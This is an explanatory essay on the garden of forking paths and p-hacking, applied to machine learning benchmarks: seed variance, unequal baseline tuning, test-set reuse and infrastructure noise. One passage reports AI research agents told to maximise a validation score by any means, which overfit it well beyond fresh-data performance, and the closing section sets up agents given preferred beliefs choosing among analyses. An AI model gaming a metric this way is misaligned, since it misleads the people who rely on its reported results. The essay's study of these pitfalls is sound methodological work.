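# The Garden of Forking Paths and Researcher Degrees of Freedom in Machine Learning Evaluation

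## Gelman and Loken's argument that one analysis can hide many

The garden of forking paths is a problem in interpreting statistical results. Anyone who analyses a data set has to make many choices, such as which observations to leave out and which groups to compare. If the data influence those choices, different data would have led to a different analysis, and the usual measures of statistical evidence can then overstate what the researcher has found. This can happen to a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken made this argument in a 2013 preprint, *The garden of forking paths*, named after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. American Scientist published an edited version, *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, in 2014. Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology, but scores for AI systems also depend on such choices, including the wording of prompts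 and the rules for marking answers.

### P-values and researcher degrees of freedom

The argument is about p-values. A researcher starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two groups do not differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as the data that the researcher observed. By convention a result counts as "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. So if there is no real difference, and the researcher settled on one test beforehand, a significant result will still turn up in 5% of studies. That is a false positive. (The p-value is not the probability that a result is due to chance, although American Scientist glosses it in nearly those words. The calculation assumes that only chance is at work and gives the probability of such data on that assumption.)

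The 5% false positive rate holds for one test. When a result could appear in any of several comparisons, the chance that at least one reaches significance by luck is higher, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. With three independent tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how easily ordinary research runs into this problem. They introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions left open in collecting and analysing data. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found that the cut-off for a "too slow" response ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. They then simulated studies with no real effect. A researcher who could test two related outcomes, or their average, got a false positive 9.5%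 of the time. When the researcher could also adjust the sample size, control for gender and drop an experimental condition, the rate rose to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and obtained the impossible result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

The simulations count a false positive whenever any of the analyses succeeds, so they describe a researcher who tries several and reports the one that worked. Gelman had called this "fishing". Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) say they coined the other common term, "p-hacking", after the 2011 article. Gelman and Loken came to regret the spread of both terms, and even of "researcher degrees of freedom", because such terms suggest that researchers knowingly tried many analyses on one data set. Worse, researchers who know they didn't do this may conclude that the problem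 does not concern them.

### One test, chosen in the light of the data

To show what they meant instead, Gelman and Loken wrote T for a test statistic (the number from which a researcher computes the p-value), y for the data, and φ for the whole bundle of choices about exclusions, coding, control variables and comparisons. They distinguished four procedures:

- T(y): only one test is available, and the researcher applies it to the data.
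- T(y; φ): many tests are available, but the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but the data helped to pick it, and other data would have led to a different φ.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs J tests and reports the best result. This is fishing.

Gelman and Loken claim that many researchers are doing T(y; φ(y)). (A later passage of the preprint mistakenly calls this "item #4", which is fishing on their list.) Researchers who hear the criticism tend to take it as an accusation of fishing. They truthfully deny fishing, which seems to imply that they fixed φ beforehand, but often they didn't do that either.

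Even a single test can have an inflated false positive rate if the researcher chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that a researcher has tried it on equal numbers of men and women. The researcher looks at the averages, sees a larger difference among the women, thinks of a good reason why the treatment should work on women, and tests only the women. Each group has a 95% chance of staying below the threshold for significance, so the chance that at least one group crosses it is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Whenever either group crosses the threshold, the group with the larger difference does. The false positive rate is therefore 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5% and the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result. With ten independent groups, it is about 40%. Real options usually overlap because they reuse the same participants,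 so the rate rises less.

The false positive rate rises because the researcher looks at the differences before choosing whether to test men or women. If the researcher had chosen by tossing a coin, the rate would have stayed at 5%.

Ed Hagen, an evolutionary anthropologist, at first took Gelman's criticism as an attack on his field but later accepted the statistical point. *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* (Hagen, 2015) explains it with two rolls of a die that both come up three. The chance of two threes is 1/36, or about 0.028, which would suggest a loaded die if someone had named threes beforehand. Nobody had, and two ones or two fives would have looked just as odd, so the relevant chance is that of any matching pair, which is 1/6.

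### Red shirts and votes

The preprint's most detailed case compares two studies published in *Psychological Science* in 2013. Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy asked 100 women online and 24 college students about the colour of their shirts. They reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Kristina Durante and colleagues surveyed women about religion and politics before the 2012 US presidential election. They reported that ovulation moved single women towards Barack Obama and women in relationships towards Mitt Romney.

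| | Beall and Tracy | Durante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile days of the cycle | 6–14 | 7–14 |
| Comparison days | all other days | 17–25 (1–6, 15–16 and 26–28 left out) |
| Main result | a difference across all women | opposite differences for single women and women in relationships |
| Analysis plan published beforehand | no | no |

Both teams could cite earlier literature for their choices. If Beall and Tracy had seen many red shirts in the first days of the cycle, they could have dropped those days and used days 17–25 for comparison, as Durante's team did, and truthfully said that they were following the literature.

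Tracy and Beall disputed this in a reply that Gelman (2013) posted on his blog as *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique*. They said they had run the studies to test one hypothesis from earlier work, including a paper of their own. They said they had combined red and pink because pink is light red, and had taken the window of days 6–14 from previous research before running any analysis. Where an exclusion rule was debatable, they reported the results both ways. They argued that a significant result for any other colour would have counted against them, and that the chance of the same false positive in two independent studies is only 0.05², or 0.0025. They challenged Gelman to calculate how many degrees of freedom it would take to explain that away.

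Gelman answered that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A difference for red alone or for pink alone would have fitted the theory. If white and grey had come out ahead, one could have argued that bland colours set off a pink face. An effect among the students but not the older women would have made sense too. A later post on the same blog, *Let’s stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), adds that the hypothesis might concern the most fertile days, or days 6–14 (which are not the most fertile), or only warm days.

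If Tracy and Beall counted a comparison only when it was significant in both samples, it would take about twenty independent comparisons to bring the false positive rate back up to 5%. The second sample therefore gave them real protection, provided they would have applied the same rules to both samples whatever the data looked like. There is reason to doubt this, because Gelman and Loken noted that 9 of the 24 students and 22% of the internet sample did not meet the study's own criterion of being more than five days from the onset of menstruation, and that Beall and Tracy included them anyway.

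Tracy and Beall then ran a new study and found no effect. They proposed that the effect depends on the weather, found some support for this in their old data, and reported that a further study of 209 participants confirmed it. Across all four samples (779 participants), with days 7–14 as the window, they still found an effect, with an odds ratio of 1.76 (p = 0.046), compared with 3.85 and 8.67 in the original samples. Gelman remarked that when they got different data, they did a different analysis. This shows φ depending on y within the same line of research, though it doesn't prove that the first paper's analysis would have changed with its data.

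Steegen et al. (2016), a team that included Gelman, reanalyzed the voting study when they introduced multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs the same analysis on every data set that defensible processing choices can produce and reports all the results. Durante and her collaborators had used five different definitions of fertile and infertile days across their papers. Combining these with options for estimating the next period, sorting women by relationship status and excluding uncertain cases gave 120 versions of the data from the first study. The original article had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships, with p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result. This finding and the one for fiscal attitudes were among the shakier of the six the team examined, with p-values spread almost evenly between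 0 and 1. A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on arbitrary choices, but it cannot show that anyone made a particular choice because of the result it gave. The method is still in use, and *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) offers a guide to it for several disciplines.

### Objections

One commenter under Tracy and Beall's reply thought it unfair to assume that they would have reported a result for white shirts when they had clearly set out to study red. More generally, Gelman and Loken seem to judge researchers by analyses the researchers never ran, which they admit looks unfair. They answer that p-values make this necessary, because a p-value is a statement about data sets that nobody observed. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to say how they would have analyzed those data sets.

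A researcher can reply that they would have run exactly the same analysis if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken find this implausible because a researcher with such a plan could have preregistered it, that is, fixed and published it before seeing the results. Similar studies in the same field also make different choices, and the stated hypothesis is usually much vaguer than the test. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they are not measurements. A researcher who would have kept to the plan has a valid p-value even without preregistration, but readers cannot check whether this is the case. Critics cannot work out the correct p-value either, because a published paper shows φ(y) for only one data set.

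Another response is to concede that the analysis depended on the data and deny that this is a problem. On this view, different data should have led to a different paper, because a paper ought to report what the researchers found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this "we found what we found" position, and they say that their own work is full of analyses that depend on the data. But researchers who take this position can no longer use the p-value as evidence. They still have the observed difference, which they must weigh against what was plausible beforehand. Gelman and Loken illustrate this with Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. If every true success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset, that result makes it more than 99%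 probable that the students' true success rate was above 50%. But given the record of earlier research on the subject, hardly anyone should start from that assumption. Readers should also consider the comparisons that Bem did not highlight.

The psychologist Mark Rubin accepts the problem in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (2017). He separates result-biased rules, under which the researcher keeps analysing until something is significant, from result-neutral ones, such as "take logarithms if the scores are skewed". He argues that neutral rules also raise the false positive rate, because repetitions of the study with other samples would follow different branches. Three such forks make eight possible tests, and he puts the resulting rate at 33.66%. In his view, preregistration does not help, since a preregistered "if skewed, then" rule still branches. He recommends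 a stricter significance threshold, which is feasible because researchers can count a neutral rule's branches.

The distinction is useful, but the figure looks wrong. It equals 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance of at least one significant result for someone who runs eight independent tests on every sample. Under a neutral rule, each sample gets one test. Suppose that 30% of samples are skewed enough to call for logarithms, and that each version of the test gives a false positive in 5% of the samples the researcher applies it to. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 5% = 5%, as with the coin toss. A fork raises the rate to the extent that it steers the analysis towards significance. Gelman therefore claims slightly too much when he writes, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, that the problem exists as long as the data affect the analysis. In practice the overstatement may matter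 little, since a researcher who decides about outliers or skewness after seeing the data has often seen the result as well.

Rubin has since moved further away. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) argues that forking paths, and even p-hacking, seldom raise the error rate that matters, because that rate belongs to the specific statistical claim reported and does not depend on what the researcher planned. He thinks the greater danger is that researchers read too much theory into a significant result. In the example of men and women, the researcher makes a false claim about women in just under 5% of studies and a false claim about men equally often, so neither claim exceeds its nominal error rate. But a reader who sees whichever claim the researcher chose to make will see a false one in 9.75% of studies. That seems the more relevant number for somebody deciding how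 far to trust published results.

Gelman and Loken expect forking paths to do the most harm when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, because chance then produces large differences throughout the data and each path can lead to a different one. With a large real effect, a big sample and precise measurement, most paths lead to the same conclusion. They place the voting study firmly among the noisy cases. It reported 40% support for Romney among women in relationships who were ovulating and 23% among the others, although polls show that very few people change their vote during a presidential campaign. Gelman and Loken conclude that the published evidence for a link between fertility and clothing is weaker than the p-values suggest. They do not say that the findings are false, and some link may exist.

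### Remedies

Where new data are easy to get, as in most of psychology, Gelman and Loken recommend running an exploratory study first, then a replication with a preregistered plan. Their example is a study by Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a sample big enough to give a 99% chance of a significant result if the first estimate was right. The replication found no significant link (p = 0.59).

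Researchers cannot collect a fresh sample of wars or financial crises. For fields that study such events, Gelman and Loken suggest analysing all the relevant comparisons, not just the significant ones, ideally in a multilevel model. Such a model estimates many comparisons together and pulls the noisier estimates towards the general average, so that one extreme result carries less weight. Gelman prefers this to preregistering a single comparison or correcting the p-value of the most extreme one. However, when there are few comparisons, the answer can depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gelman also does not expect a change of statistic to be enough. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, he warned that people can twist confidence intervals, Bayes factors and cross-validation in the same way.

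Gelman and Loken doubt the value of preregistration in their own field. They mostly study public data on elections and the economy that they and others have already examined many times, so a plan written "before" seeing the data would mean little. They also say that their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. For example, in Gelman's work on rich and poor voters in rich and poor states, the pattern emerged only after many looks at the data, and analyses of other elections then confirmed it. Simmons and colleagues are much keener on preregistration. They see no counterargument to it for researchers who collect new data, because a plan leaves everyone free to explore and lets readers tell which analyses came first. They make an exception for researchers who use existing data sets. Like Gelman and Loken, they advise these researchers to disclose every measure and exclusion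 and to show that the result survives many equally valid ways of analysing the data.

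## How the argument applies to machine learning scores

A typical machine learning paper reports a score rather than a p-value and claims that a new model or method has beaten the best published score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Researchers make many choices in getting from a model to a score, so Gelman and Loken's question applies here too: would the researchers have made the same choices if the results had been different?

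### Training, validation and test data

Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data, the training set, and measure its performance on a held-back part, the test set. They also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that a model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting weights, and a different seed gives a somewhat different score.

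Researchers are supposed to choose between settings using a third part of the data, the validation set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. Anyone who picks the model with the fewest errors on the test set will underestimate how many errors it makes on other data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set is no longer a true test set once the modeller has learned something from it.

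In practice, organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune and report on the same public data. For example, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) that the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same validation set.

### The four procedures in a model comparison

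Gelman and Loken's four procedures apply to machine learning scores as follows, where y now stands for the test results and φ for the choices made in producing a score.

| Procedure | In a model comparison | Effect on the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| T(y) | The benchmark prescribes every setting, and the researcher runs the model once | No bias |
| T(y; φ) | The researcher fixes the settings beforehand, or chooses them on validation data | No bias |
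| T(y; φ(y)) | The researcher looks at the test scores, adjusts something and reports the final result | Bias if the adjustments tend to favour the new model |
| T(y; φ_best(y)) | The researcher makes many runs and reports the best | Upward bias that grows with the number of runs |

Suppose that a new model scores badly, and its developers find that the scoring software missed many of its answers because of their format. They loosen the rule for extracting answers and run the test again. The repair is sensible, but if the new model had won at the first attempt, they might never have checked the format. The older model may have lost points in the same way without anyone checking. The choice of extraction rule therefore depends on the results, as in T(y; φ(y)), even though the developers did not try several rules and pick the one that gave the best score.

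Changing the analysis in a psychology study does not change the participants, but changing the learning rate in machine learning produces a different model, which may really be better. When researchers choose settings by their test set scores, the gain in score is therefore a mixture of real improvement and luck.

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which Gelman co-wrote, draws on hundreds of papers to compare the problems of social psychology and machine learning. Researchers in psychology implicitly optimise for statistical significance, while those in machine learning implicitly optimise for beating the best previous score. Both groups sometimes decide how to process their data after seeing how the choice affects the result. In machine translation, for instance, researchers can raise accuracy by filtering awkward examples out of the data. They can also choose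 a favourable measure of performance, leave out a simple baseline (the older method that serves as the comparison), or put less effort into tuning it. Many papers do not say how many models the researchers trained before the one they highlight, so the published score describes the best case rather than the expected one.

Hullman and colleagues collected criticisms and did not measure how often these problems occur. However, *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) lists 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions.

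### How much selection adds

Suppose that a laboratory tests the same model N times and reports the best score, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With two runs, the higher score equals their average plus half the distance between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2σ, and its average size is √(2/π) times that, or 1.13σ. The higher score therefore exceeds the mean by 0.56σ on average. For larger N, the expected gain from reporting the best score is σ times N∫z f(z) F(z)^(N−1) dz, where f and F are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

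| Runs | Expected gain of the best run | Gain if σ is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.4 points |

If σ is 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs raises the expected score by 2.3 points without any improvement in the model. If a competitor with an equally good model reports a single run, the laboratory will score higher ten times out of eleven, since each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Reporting the average of the ten runs would remove the bias.

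A laboratory can also avoid inflating its reported score by choosing among runs on separate validation data. If it picks the run with the best validation score and reports that run's test score, luck on the validation questions does not carry over to the test questions. When the runs differ only by luck, choosing among them produces no expected gain in the test score. When the runs are separately trained models and some are better than others, the laboratory ends up with a better model, and the test score measures it without bias. This works only if the laboratory does not choose again after seeing the test score.

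Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, simulated how selecting the best runs affects a comparison of methods. Differentially private learning adds noise during training to limit what the finished model reveals about any one person's data, and this noise makes results vary more. They fine-tuned the same image classifier with 500 different seeds at each of several privacy levels, and also without privacy noise. Then they drew ten runs at random, called the best three the "proposed method", and compared them with three randomly drawn runs as the "baseline". Both groups came from the same method, so any apparent improvement was false. They repeated this comparison 1,000 times for each level.

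By a common rule of thumb, a new method wins if its mean minus one standard deviation is above the baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. The "proposed method" won by this rule between 345 and 402 times in 1,000. It won by a paired t-test, at the usual 0.05 threshold, between 141 and 191 times. Bao and Bindschaedler would have expected about 50 t-test wins without selection. The lowest counts, 345 and 141, came from ordinary training without privacy noise, so the problem also occurs outside private learning.

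The false leads were small. The best three of ten runs average 1.07σ above the mean, and σ was only 0.23 points at the strictest privacy level, so the typical lead was about a quarter of a point. But researchers claim records on small margins. While checking another group's method, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a new record with a powerful pretrained model and a little tuning, which they argue was not a meaningful improvement.

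### Unequal tuning

A new method can also score higher than a baseline because its inventors tuned it more. This was shown early on for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants that were claimed to improve on earlier ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven of them similar architectures and tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters for each on four image data sets. Most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. A "bad" variant could outperform a "good" one if it had a much larger tuning budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the range of results to expect from a given budget, not just the best result.

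The same problem has appeared in language model training. An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's weights during training, and the usual choice has been AdamW. Several papers claimed that their alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these papers had compared their optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. When they tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

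Giving every method the same settings does not solve the problem, because the best settings differ between methods. The best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Careful tuning does not settle every ranking either. Wen and colleagues report that another benchmark from the same year ranked different optimizers highest, which they attribute largely to its smaller batches of training data.

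Two papers reached similar conclusions about LoRA, a way of adapting a language model by training a small number of added weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and concluded that badly chosen learning rates had given a false impression of progress. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of school mathematics problems at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. With each method at its best learning rate, plain LoRA did better than most of the variants. A paper that tested only the low rate could have accurately reported an 11-point gain for LoRA-GA.

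These studies do not show why the baselines were badly tuned. Researchers may have copied a baseline's settings from an older paper, which makes the comparison unfair but does not depend on the result. They may instead have tuned their own method until it won and then stopped, in which case the choice does depend on the result. The published table would look the same either way. Validation data do not prevent researchers from crediting the method with a gain that came from tuning, because the better-tuned model does perform better on new data.

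### The debate about reused test sets

The main reply to this argument is that machine learning has better defences than psychology. Researchers test on data the model has not learned from, they can often repeat a run easily, and their samples are large. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 0.5 points for 10,000. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that even testing many models on a set this large is little cause for concern, provided that all the models were ready before the first test.

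In practice, researchers design each new model after seeing how the last one scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the risk with an experiment in which an analyst used held-out data to check which variables were related to the outcome, then tested the resulting classifier on the same data and got a score that was too high. Since thousands of papers had used the same few image benchmarks, many people suspected that the field's apparent progress was partly due to reusing the same test data.

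In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this suspicion by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The models with the highest original scores lost the least accuracy, whereas the latest models should have lost the most if years of adjustment to the old test sets had caused the drop. Each point of progress on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. A follow-up study of about a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, which had fresh test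 data from the same source as the original test data, also found little sign of overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks to compare tuning on the test set, which textbooks forbid, with tuning on validation data. Test-set tuning raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same settings in nearly half of the runs, because good settings tend to be good on any sample. The ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two.

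In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), who cite Gelman and Loken, suggest that overfitting is limited because successful strategies are usually short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room for the quirks of a particular data set. If n validation examples can influence the final model only by selecting one of M possible messages, then with probability 1 − δ the model's error rate on those examples is within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) of its true rate. This margin grows slowly with M because M is inside a logarithm. In one of their examples, with 5,000 validation examples, increasing M from 1 possible history of feedback to 14 million widens the margin only from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

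Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another, which had no access to the validation data, received a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and could largely match the first agent's results. But when agents were given the validation data and told to maximise the validation score by any means, at 38 of 102 checkpoints that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Short descriptions did not reproduce these gains. The usual way of searching for models therefore seems to provide much of the protection against overfitting, and a researcher or an agent under pressure may search differently.

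The reassuring results mostly concern rankings. Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings replicate surprisingly well but absolute scores do not. In the 2019 ImageNet replication, the best model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and Recht and colleagues could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest of their new images. A stable ranking therefore doesn't support a claim that a model has reached human level or passed some other fixed threshold.

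Rankings also hold only if researchers tune all models the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.23% to 85.96% when Fregonara and colleagues tuned both models on validation data. Tuning only RoBERTa on the test set would have put it ahead, at 87.13%. Their experiment covered single random searches of 30 settings each, so it did not measure the effect of years of selection by a whole field.

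The image replications also did not examine choices such as prompts and answer extraction, which matter for language models. A laboratory can repeat a test ten times in an afternoon, without recruiting new participants as a psychologist would have to. These reruns help only if researchers report all of them, since a laboratory can just as easily publish only the best result.

Benchmarks that measure several things at once may also be more vulnerable. One explanation for why reused test sets have stayed reliable is that researchers respond only to scores that clearly beat the previous best, and these reveal little about the test data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has many criteria, because many more models can then be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model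 benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the feedback covered individual tasks, the attacker's system came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback covered only the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

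## Experiments that repeat an evaluation with different choices

Researchers can find out how much a score depends on a choice by changing only that choice and rerunning the evaluation. Four recent studies did this, mainly varying the random seed, the sampling settings, the computer and the analyst's beliefs. The studies measure how much these choices could bias a score, but not how often researchers exploit them.

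### Random seeds and small tests

A language model writes one token at a time, usually by drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated. The seed fixes the draws, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models from about early 2025, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three mathematics tests with 20 seeds each.

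The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points. This is partly because some of the tests are small. AIME 2024, an American school competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. On a test with 500 questions, most of the standard deviations in the paper's main results table are below 2 points. Still, 15 looks too high for a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. No model in the same table has a standard deviation above 8.9 on AIME 2024. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

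At the time, many groups claimed to have improved such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, on the same hardware and software, with ten seeds. The base model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Three models called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Many of the claimed gains were within the variation in the base model's scores, and only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Reinforcement learning did help other base models, in one case raising the score on the 500-question test from 51.7% to 73.5%.

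The range of the base model's scores is a fair comparison for a single run but too strict for an average. The model STILL-3 beat the base model by an average of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 over ten seeds. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for that difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On the newer AIME 2025, its lead was only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6.

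Random draws probably do not explain the Open-RS gains either. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the developers had averaged 32 answers per question, which should have reduced this variation to about one point. Some other difference in the set-up seems a more likely explanation. When Hochlehnert's team ran the same models on five computing clusters, scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Chance explains part of that gap, since if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by about 4 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.

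### Why scores vary at temperature 0

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three open models with two temperatures and two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the output. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

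The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by 1.7 points on average. Many papers report a gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each agent, and some of those gains could be due to chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the temperatures the developers recommend, even though a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token and should in theory produce identical runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles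 requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks.

Because the model bases each new token on all the earlier ones, one changed token can send an agent in another direction. In one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 agreed for 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 only delayed the first difference, moving its median position from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a long attempt.

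These models were well behind the best systems of late 2026, but newer agents' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making software run faster, reports three rounds for each of eight agents, with standard deviations between rounds of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview came first every time, with scores between 32.7% and 40.2%, and only agents with similar scores swapped places. Variation of this size can reverse a narrow lead but is unlikely to reorder a whole leaderboard.

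### Computing resources

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and version 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system had treated the recommendations as strict limits and shut down any attempt that exceeded them, even briefly. The leaderboard used a more lenient system.

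Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the success rate did not change measurably (p = 0.40), since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that had been out of reach. In one task, for example, some models start by installing large data science packages, which use up the memory under a tight limit before the model starts writing its solution. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need much less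 memory. An evaluation can reasonably test either how economically models work under a tight limit or how well they use extra resources under a generous one.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The company found the same trend in several Claude models but did not test other developers' models rigorously, so the experiment does not show whether a different memory limit would change the ranking. If all models gained equally, the limit would matter only for comparisons between scores from different set-ups.

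Anthropic examined its limits because its scores disagreed with the leaderboard and many tasks were crashing. A developer satisfied with a high score would have had less reason to check them, as with the answer-extraction rule in the previous section.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, and agents run into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Changing the resources now requires a new major version number, so that developers know they must rerun their models. The maintainers still have some discretion, since Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time limit or the cap on output length, and they did not switch on a higher cap that might have helped it.

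### Agents with opposite beliefs

The experiments described so far varied settings without regard to the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou studied what happens when an analyst has a preferred answer. Their study concerns data analysis, not benchmarks. AI agents examined four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposite belief, for a total of 160 analyses. Both groups had the same data, underlying model and instruction to analyse rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its main finding.

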